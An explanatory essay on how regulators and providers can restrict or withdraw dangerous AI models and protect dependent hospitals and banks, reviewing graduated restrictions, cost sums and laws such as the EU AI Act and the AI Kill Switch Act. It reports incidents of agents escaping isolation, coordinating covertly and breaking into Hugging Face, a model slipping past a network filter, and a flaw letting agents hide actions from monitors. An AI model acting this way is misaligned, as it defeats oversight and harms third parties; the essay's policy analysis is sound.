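Even a hospital with good fallbacks may fall behind after its model is withdrawn, and its managers may ask to keep using the old model for urgent notes. A bank authority would normally grant a similar request to keep a failed bank's payment system running, because the system is as safe as it was before the bank failed. But when a provider withdraws a model because it is dangerous, the service the hospital wants to keep may itself be the danger.

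The answer depends mainly on where the danger comes from. If a few customers are abusing the model, the provider can cut them off and keep serving a hospital that relies on it. If the model itself is acting against its instructions, the hospital is exposed to the same fault as everyone else, even if its staff use the model responsibly.

### From a cap on requests to a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues describe a range of responses, most of them milder than a shutdown, partly because a developer with milder options may act sooner. These responses apply only to models the developer still controls, since nobody can enforce such limits on an open-weight model.

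| Response | Examples | Who keeps the model |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block known abusers, or serve only an approved list | Everyone else, or only the list |
| Limits on volume | Cap the requests per hour, the number of users or the number of applications | Most users, but with less of it |
| Limits on features | Filter dangerous output; stop customers training the model further; restrict what it does unsupervised | Everyone, with fewer abilities |
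| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes work; cut the model off from other programs; offer a narrower version | Customers whose work is still allowed |
| Shutdown | Remove the model, and perhaps earlier versions, until independent reviewers approve its return | Nobody |

A developer can combine these. For example, it might stop ordinary customers from training the model on their own data but let outside auditors continue.

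In a scenario the three researchers invented, a developer raises the number of requests that customers may send each hour. Programs that used to stall a few minutes into every hour can now run without a break, and start-ups build products on them. Journalists then discover that opposition forces have used the model to destabilise a small country's government, and that other, unidentified users have been using it to look for secrets about computer chips. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except the safety-critical customers it has already approved, such as emergency services and energy companies. It spends several months finding the attackers and adding protections before it lifts the limit.

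The exemption makes sense because emergency services use the model for narrow tasks and nobody suspects them of misusing it. But an ambulance service that gets the model through a software firm could lose access along with the firm's other customers, unless someone had told the developer about the service in advance.

### When customers misuse the model

A list of trusted users works best against misuse. The US government used one in June to restore access to Mythos 5 for about 100 organisations while Fable 5 remained unavailable. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a similar arrangement for security specialists, who face fewer obstacles but still may not use the models to steal data, make malware or test systems without permission.

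Criminals can still take over accounts at approved organisations. Suppose 100 approved organisations have 50 users each, and criminals take over one account in 10,000 every month. With 5,000 accounts, there is about a 39% chance each month that they take over at least one. This is still much safer than serving millions of strangers, but the provider has to keep monitoring the approved accounts, and every organisation it adds raises the risk a little.

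### When one kind of output is bad

Suppose a model writes good letters but starts to get children's medicine doses wrong. The provider should ban its use for dosing and still allow letter writing. Limiting the model to a list of trusted customers would not solve the problem, because a hospital is among the most trustworthy customers and has the most to lose from a wrong dose. Under the ban, safety-critical customers would lose part of the service first, the opposite of the request-limit scenario.

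Banning one use of a model works only if the fault is confined to that use and the provider can recognise it. A request from a hospital's software may not show whether the answer will go into a letter or a prescription, so the hospital, rather than the provider, may have to switch off the dosing feature. If nobody knows how far the fault extends, the provider can't be sure that banning one use is enough. O'Brien and colleagues point out that some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, are better kept away from AI from the start than protected with a fallback.

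### When the model acts against its instructions

The best example so far began inside OpenAI, which was testing its models' cyber abilities with reduced safeguards in July 2026. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

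The user here was OpenAI, which would be on any list of trusted users. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the test.

OpenAI says its tests since then suggest that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, the safeguards would have provided the protection regardless of the user's character. Keeping a dangerous model available to a list of trusted customers could even make things worse, because they tend to connect models to the most sensitive systems, such as hospital records or power networks.

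Limiting what the model can do is more useful. A note-writing model that only returns text to a doctor has far fewer ways to cause harm than an agent with passwords and internet access. The hospital might have a good case for keeping a version without that access, provided investigators had found no sign of the model misleading people in its text.

### When someone has stolen the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the provider, so neither limiting access to trusted users nor shutting the model down would stop them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring and controlling models in use. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen, but none was adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that runs the model itself. Further training also removes the controls built into a model. Controls on the surrounding platform can survive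 this, but a thief can avoid them by running the model on private machines.

Withdrawing the model from a hospital would not hinder such a thief, so the hospital could reasonably keep it. The exception is when the stolen copy helps attackers get into other systems. In another hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, one company's most powerful model leaks, and people use it to find ways past the filters on a second company's model, which starts giving out instructions for making airborne rabies. The second company considers keeping its model available to approved customers but decides against it, because attackers could use the leaked model to break into their accounts. It shuts its model down, moves safety-critical customers to weaker systems or to people, and restores service only after training its defences against the leaked model.

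### What a trillion-dollar risk costs per day

Suppose a model could contribute to a disaster that costs $1 trillion, and the chance of this is one in a million each day the model stays on. The expected cost is $1 trillion ÷ 1,000,000 = $1 million a day. If switching the model off would cost its users $5 million a day in disruption, leaving it on is cheaper. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected cost is $10 million a day and switching it off is cheaper. The two costs are equal at a chance of one in 200,000.

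Now suppose the chance is one in 100,000 and the provider could restrict the model to a trusted list. Essential work would continue, so disruption would cost only $2 million a day. The list might remove 95% of the danger if the problem is misuse, but perhaps only 20% if the model acts on its own. These are the total daily costs.

| Choice | Danger from misuse | Danger from the model's own actions |
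|---|---|---|
| Leave it on for everyone | $10 million | $10 million |
| Restrict it to a trusted list | $0.5 million + $2 million = $2.5 million | $8 million + $2 million = $10 million |
| Switch it off | $5 million | $5 million |

Limiting access to a list of users results in the least total harm when the danger is misuse. When the danger is a model that acts on its own, the list results in as much harm as doing nothing and twice as much as a shutdown. With these figures, the list is better than a shutdown only if it removes more than 70% of the danger.

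Good fallbacks also strengthen the case for switching the model off. If customers were so well prepared that a shutdown cost only $500,000 a day, switching it off would be cheaper than leaving it on, even if the risk were one in a million.

### Why these sums are fragile

Nobody can estimate the daily chance of such a disaster to within a factor of ten, and in this example the answer changes within that range. Experience is not much help, because if something has not happened in n days, the usual rule of thumb gives 95% confidence only that its daily chance is below 3/n. Showing that the chance is below one in 200,000 would take 600,000 days without a disaster, or more than 1,600 years.

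A small doubt about the estimate can also account for most of the expected cost. Suppose an official is 99% sure that the chance is one in a million but sees a 1% possibility that it is one in a thousand. The average is about 11 in a million, which makes the expected cost about $11 million a day, almost all of it from the 1% possibility.

The sum also treats a trillion-dollar disaster as equal to a million days of $1 million losses. A business can usually recover from a few weeks of disruption, but a disaster on that scale could kill many people, and nobody could undo it. A shutdown can also kill people if a hospital has no fallback, so caution does not always favour switching off. It usually does when essential services are covered and investigators expect to learn more within days. Ten unnecessary days off would cost $50 million in the example, and the model could then return.

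The people who estimate the danger and the disruption have a stake in the result. The provider knows most about the danger but loses revenue if its model is withdrawn. Customers know most about the disruption and have little reason to understate it. Officials would be blamed for a disaster, while others would bear most of the harm from an unnecessary shutdown. In June, most of the public evidence that Amazon's technique was harmless came from Anthropic. A regulator could at least require each side to publish its estimates, which would show whether they disagreed about the danger or the disruption.

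### Who gets Astra's cyber abilities

OpenAI used several of these restrictions together when it prepared to release GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), which the company published on 1 September, rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI prepared separately for two dangers, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model.

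OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more often as a defence against malicious users. In the company's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters check the requests that Astra does not refuse. OpenAI also limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, with a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue to follow.

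The testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI declined to name the testers, so outsiders cannot check whether it chose them because they most need the model for defence or because it most wants them as customers. Fortune also reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

A list of approved users also leaves out people who might deserve to be on it. Sam Altman wrote on 7 August that OpenAI did not consider it a good strategy "to keep powerful models to a chosen few" (quoted in Fiegerman, 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*). He has a commercial reason to sell Astra widely, but his objection is reasonable. A small clinic or a water company abroad may need better defences as much as a large bank does, and has less chance of getting onto an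 American company's list.

OpenAI relies on training to control Astra's own actions, and on monitors that check the model's reasoning and stop activity that looks unauthorised. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into off-limits systems 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own results, under test conditions.

The monitors sometimes stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If the request came through the API, the task stops. A hospital that runs Astra inside its own software would need a fallback for these interruptions even while the model remained available.

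OpenAI held back some of Astra's abilities before any customer had used them, so the restrictions were not a withdrawal. Removing those abilities after customers had used them for a year would have been harder.

### Whether customers lost service in the September pause

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog when it got past a weak network filter and consulted an outside chatbot, which was not part of its task. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that a monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours because the automatic stop staff expected did not happen. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) had described a stricter rule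 in August, under which staff should pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) links the decision to a disclosure, made hours earlier, about agents that had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. But Exame reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, which puts its start at about 20 September, the day of the chatbot incident.

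Customers do not appear to have lost service. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* lists training and internal use among the activities OpenAI restarted. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes the research settings the company tightened from the settings where customers use its released models. Neither mentions an interruption for customers, although a company would be unlikely to advertise one.

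That month, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Limiting new sign-ups protected existing subscribers. A provider that withdraws a model could do the same to reserve capacity for hospitals on its remaining models.

OpenAI also decided not to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Nobody had built anything on that model, so withholding it disrupted no one's work. The September decisions show that OpenAI will stop a project even when doing so sets the company back somewhat, but they are weak evidence of how it would act if millions of customers would also lose access.

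### Too useful to switch off

When hospitals cannot do without a model, its provider is in a strong position to resist a regulator that wants it shut down. O'Brien and colleagues expect dependence to grow as more people use a model for more sensitive work, increasing the pressure on the developer from customers, shareholders and possibly regulators to keep it running. A cautious company also risks losing its customers to a less cautious one.

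If calling a model critical protected it from withdrawal, providers would have a reason to make their models critical. They could sell cheaply to hospitals, make switching awkward and lobby for the label. Customers would have less reason to pay for fallbacks, since they could expect the model to be exempt. Large banks were in a similar position before 2008, when governments were afraid to close them.

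This is a serious objection to exempting models, but a much weaker one to identifying critical functions. A regulator that does not know which hospitals rely on a model may switch it off without knowing the consequences, or be too worried to act. The regulator should therefore tie any exemption to the hospital's urgent work, so that it ends when something else can do that work. Three conditions would make the exemption harder to abuse.

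**The exemption expires on a fixed day** unless the hospital makes a new case for it. A regulator could also reduce it in steps, allowing the 3,000 urgent notes a day for two weeks, 1,500 a day for the next two weeks and none after that. Deadlines slip, as when the Pentagon took more than five weeks longer than planned to stop using Claude. The model should therefore shut off by default, and someone other than the person who granted the exemption should decide on any extension.

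**Outside review.** OpenAI itself judged that its protections were good enough to restart training on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in its internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. Reviewers need enough access and time to do so. A government is an awkward reviewer if it is also a customer, as the US government is for Astra's cyber abilities.

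O'Brien and colleagues suggest drug trials as a precedent. When a participant in a vaccine trial falls ill, an independent safety board can pause the trial, investigate and recommend whether to restart, and regulators can accept the recommendation or ask for more information. This can be slow. AstraZeneca had to satisfy regulators in five countries before resuming one of its COVID-19 vaccine trials.

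In September, OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition outsiders cannot check. Perez notes that Anthropic's models returned in stages in June and that their return depended on evidence, but he found that none of the forty laws and other instruments he examined fully explains when operation may resume. Before a model returns, a regulator could require the provider to reproduce the fault, let an outside team test the repair against the original problem and variations on it, and check its older models for the same fault.

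These conditions are easier to agree on before a model has a problem, while nobody knows whose model will need them first. Providers also have a reason to accept them, because a company that knows what would allow its model to return has less to fear from switching it off.

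## What do laws require when a model is withdrawn?

Two sets of laws are relevant when an AI model is withdrawn. Some let an authority stop a model, or require companies to be able to stop one. Others require organisations, mostly in finance, to keep their services going when a supplier fails. Lawmakers wrote the two sets separately, and neither would help a hospital much if it lost the model it uses to write notes.

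### The European Commission's power over models

Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider of a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A request is binding, because the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Perez gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

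Under Article 93, the Commission may require a provider to reduce a model's risks only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk across the EU. It may require withdrawal without such an evaluation, as long as the request is "necessary and appropriate". General EU law would still require the Commission to act proportionately, but Article 93 doesn't require it to weigh the disruption to the model's users.

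Customers may get some warning, because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting anything. The dialogue is optional, and nobody has to tell the provider's customers about it. The Commission would probably skip this step if it considered a model as urgent a threat as US officials considered Fable 5 in June.

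The AI Act's definition of recalling an AI system includes disabling one that deployers already use. A provider can easily disable a model that it runs itself, but not an open-weight model.

### Stop buttons in high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which include some used in healthcare, recruitment and public benefits. Suppliers of these systems must include a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". The staff the deployer assigns to oversee the system may use the button, but no public authority may. A deployer that has reason to think the system is risky even when used as instructed must stop using it and inform the supplier and the national authority.

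Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state. A robot arm is usually safe once it stops moving, but a system that sorts patients' messages may be at its most dangerous when it stops, because nobody is reading the messages.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. Shelby describes a May 2026 agreement to postpone them until December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The change took effect in July.

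National authorities can also restrict, prohibit, recall or withdraw a high-risk system if its supplier doesn't correct formal faults such as missing technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Article 83*. The underlying model would keep running for everyone else, but a clinic that used the system would have to find another way to do the work.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would add

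The US government used an export control to stop Fable 5 in June. Congressman Ted Lieu's office complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that officials "had to awkwardly use an export law". Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 23 July. Congress had not passed it by early October.

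The bill would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. If a "covered incident" occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action. These incidents include:

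- behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage
- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

A company that disobeyed an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the maximum fine would be almost 15 times that amount.

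The bill would also require the Secretary to write rules about the shutdown capability and, in doing so, to consider a graduated set of measures. One of these, in the clause Perez cites, is moving a dependent operation "to a backup system or an earlier version of such technology". Under another provision, the Secretary would have to consider "the risk that such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure".

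Both provisions concern how the rules are written, and the Secretary could consider them and still not require backups. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says developers could have to move dependent services to a backup, but that is true only if the Secretary requires it. The emergency section doesn't list a backup among the actions an order may include. The list isn't exhaustive, so an order might still require one, but that would work only if someone had already prepared it.

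Under the bill, the company would have to tell users about an order and how it might affect them "to the extent practicable", with no minimum notice. Only the company could appeal, and it would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, so a model could be off for a week before the first decision. If the Secretary didn't answer, that would count as a refusal, and the company could then go to court. A hospital would have no right to ask for an exemption for urgent notes. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) mentions the concern about business continuity.

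The bill fits the June suspension badly, although Lieu's office presents it as an answer to both that event and OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards during testing, and the bill excludes events that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing". No deaths or large losses were known at the time. A jailbreak is also something a user does to a model, so it is hard to describe as the model pursuing its own goal. An official with the same evidence as in June might have to use export controls again.

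The Hugging Face incident comes closer to meeting the bill's definitions, because OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked another company. OpenAI could still argue that the attack was part of a structured test. The Secretary could update by rule which companies and systems the law covers, but the bill gives no similar power to widen the list of incidents.

Perez sees two further gaps. The Secretary would have to wait for an incident, even if harm was plainly imminent, and an order would have no time limit or conditions for turning the model back on. The bill does require the company to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which would help investigators decide whether the model could return.

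### California's "full shutdown"

California's legislature had already tried something similar in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. As Perez quotes the bill, it would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the model, any training of it, and every derivative under the developer's control. In such a shutdown, a hospital would also have lost its fallback if that was a fine-tuned version of the same model on the developer's machines.

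SB 1047 would also have required developers to state in advance when they would carry out a full shutdown, taking into account the risk that it "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure". Perez considers the bill the first proposal to recognise that stopping a model can itself cause harm.

In California, the developer would have weighed the disruption during the emergency itself, while under the federal bill the Secretary would weigh it in general terms when writing rules. The developer might cite infrastructure to justify keeping a dangerous model running because it earns money. The Secretary has less reason to do that, but rules written a year earlier won't account for hospitals that have come to rely on the model since.

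### Seven binding instruments out of forty

Perez compared forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI. He found binding requirements to stop a system or service in only seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when to restart.

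The proportion depends on what one counts. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would make the proportion seven out of 28. Twelve more are technical standards, company policies and international documents, most of which could not bind anyone. Perez also leaves out laws that do not mainly govern AI, so the export controls that stopped Fable 5 are not counted. His finding about coordination and restart doesn't depend on these choices.

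This table compares five of the instruments with the two American bills. The last column describes what the provisions on stopping a system include for people who depend on it.

| Law or bill | Who can order or carry out a stop | Trigger | Protection for dependent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission, through the provider | When "necessary and appropriate" | None |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency, through the developer, provider or user | Imminent harm to life or body | The recipient may refuse for "good cause" |
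| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers; government agencies | A serious incident | None |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | Providers; regulators | A major security threat; a refusal to correct violations | Notice before a service ends |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The provider, by revoking a licence | A customer's removal of the ability to label AI content | None |
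| AI Kill Switch Act (not law) | The Secretary of Homeland Security, through the company | A covered incident | Notice where practicable |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | Conditions that the developer sets in advance | The developer considers critical infrastructure |

Korea's law is the most direct. The head of any central agency may ask for an "emergency shutdown", and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this power would work in a real emergency, because so many agencies share it and no institution coordinates its use. A hospital might argue that danger to its patients is good cause, but the article doesn't settle this.

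The Chinese rules are unusual in covering services such as AI companions. Providers must plan for the end of a service as a stage in its life and notify users in advance. These requirements would have helped people who used GPT-4o for company when OpenAI first removed it.

California's labelling law can require a fast withdrawal but makes no provision for its effects. If a customer changes a licensed system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out, and the customer must stop using the system. A business that made the change by accident would have about four days to replace the system.

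### How often anyone stops harmful AI

To see why stops fail, Perez also studied 1,213 reported cases of harm in the public AI Incident Database. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each classified every case separately, and Perez settled some of their disagreements. In 972 cases, or 80%, nobody stopped the system. He judged that a way to stop it existed but was not used in 340 of these cases, and that one was possible but did not exist in the other 632.

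Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of the 632 cases, and technology was missing in the other 126. But for agentic systems, which take many steps with little supervision, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. New legal powers would therefore do little for these systems unless companies also had to build the means to stop them.

The two models agreed only 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible. Perez's rules also class deepfakes and similar content on platforms as legal failures, which raises the legal share. When he recoded the 78 cases decided by one of these rules as technical failures, the legal share fell from 80% to 68%. The study also provides little evidence on the costs of withdrawing a widely used model, since the database collects cases of harm from AI systems rather than harm from switching them off.

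### Continuity law in finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems and report incidents. Shelby argues that all these duties cover an AI system supporting a financial service, because it is information technology. On this reading, a bank can't leave oversight of its AI supplier to its ethics committee alone.

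For services that support critical or important functions, DORA also requires exit plans and a contractual transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves elsewhere. The transition period helps if the supplier raises its prices or retires a model. If the Commission orders a dangerous model off the market, the supplier can't keep providing it, and the bank's exit plan has to work immediately.

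EU authorities can also supervise critical technology suppliers directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google sells its own AI models through its cloud business, so one major AI developer was partly covered, but as a technology supplier and not because anyone had judged its models critical.

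UK regulators published rules for critical third parties in November 2024, but the rules apply only to suppliers that the finance ministry designates. In July 2026, Shelby wrote that commentators still expected AI and cloud companies to be designated, which suggests that no AI developer had been by then. A designated supplier must prepare for the orderly end of a service, including its transfer to someone else where possible. This requirement comes closer than the other rules to what customers of a withdrawn model need, because it provides for the service ending.

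Shelby notes that when many firms build services on the same few models, no single firm can observe the shared dependence or remove it through its own controls. Designating an AI developer would let financial supervisors examine that dependence. They could require OpenAI to plan for banks that lose a model, but hospitals using the same model would benefit only if the plan happened to cover them.

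### What the EU Data Act adds

The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier to leave a cloud provider. A customer needs to give no more than two months' notice, and the old provider normally has 30 days to help with the move while keeping the service running.

Whether the Act covers access to an AI model is debatable. It applies to "data processing services", a term broad enough to include software that customers use over the internet, which a hosted model closely resembles. But the definition concerns shared computing resources that customers can adjust to their needs, and a company that sells only a model's answers might argue that it does not offer these.

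Even if the Act applies, it helps customers who choose to leave and doesn't require a provider to keep a withdrawn model running. A customer could take its own data, such as stored conversations and documents, but not the model's weights. It might also be able to take a search index, though the index would be useless with a different embedding model. The rules are most useful before a withdrawal, when a hospital needs copies of its material to set up a second provider.

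### A duty on hospitals, banks and utilities

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities owe the people they serve a duty to "sustain essential services during an AI-related interruption". They would have to provide only a defined minimum of service, "enough to triage patients, authorize payments, or maintain water supplies". Each sector would have its own rules, because an interruption does more harm in some sectors than in others.

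A hospital that writes 10,000 notes a day might have to show only that it could write the 3,000 urgent ones without its usual model. That minimum should depend on what patients need, even if the hospital can't yet meet it.

Perez writes that no existing continuity law requires organisations to be able to work without AI. He cites American rules on health records, electricity and banking, which require emergency and recovery plans but not this ability. British financial firms already face a similar duty under the rules on impact tolerances, which the FCA applies to AI as it does to other technology. The legal gap is therefore wider for hospitals and water companies than for British banks.

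The authority that orders a stop would also need a plan for working without the systems it might switch off. Perez wants emergency orders to identify the activity they stop, limit disruption to other users, give reasons, and expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. Each order would also specify the conditions for restarting and who may certify that the company has met them. Under these rules, an order like the one in June would have listed what Anthropic had to do, and Fable 5's customers could have better estimated how long they would need their fallbacks.

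Some damage continues after a stop, so Perez also wants limits on what an AI agent can make permanent. For risky actions, the law could require a delay so a person can intervene, such as holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. Institutions would keep offline copies of essential records and test that they can restore them. These copies would also help a hospital whose model is withdrawn for other reasons, if staff can read them without the model.

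### Or on the provider

Perez's own account of how little deployers know is a good argument for giving providers part of this duty. Hospitals and banks often notice harm before the provider does, but they can't inspect the model. An airline doesn't build its aircraft, but it employs engineers and keeps flight data, and independent investigators examine accidents. A hospital mostly has to rely on what the provider tells it. Under the AI Act, a hospital that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must inform the provider before the authority. Perez proposes that the hospital inform both at once and get access to the provider's testing records.

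The provider is also better placed to check whether its recommended replacement has the same fault. If 5,000 hospitals each ran this check, they would repeat the same work with worse information.

If only providers had a duty, clinics would have less reason to keep nurses, and a provider can't hire nurses for a clinic. National regulators would also struggle to enforce that duty. A Spanish health authority can inspect a Spanish hospital, but it may have no power over a company in San Francisco.

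A continuity duty should apply to whoever runs the model, who may not be the system's legal provider. Under the AI Act, a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or changes it substantially, normally becomes the system's provider. The original provider then has to supply information and technical help, mainly so that the new provider can show the system meets the rules. If a small software firm sold a clinic a relabelled AI system, a duty on "the provider" might fall on that firm, which has no older model to offer and no control over the machines that run the model.

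The duty also couldn't require the company to keep supplying the model, as in DORA's transition period, because that would conflict with an order to stop. A workable version would require the company to know its essential customers and help them move to a model it has checked. The hospital would remain responsible for its minimum service if this failed.

Such a duty would be expensive for small companies. A revenue threshold like the $500 million in the AI Kill Switch Act would spare them, but it would also exempt a small company that made the only good model for reading a certain kind of scan. The bank test would handle that case better, because it takes into account how easily a service can be replaced.
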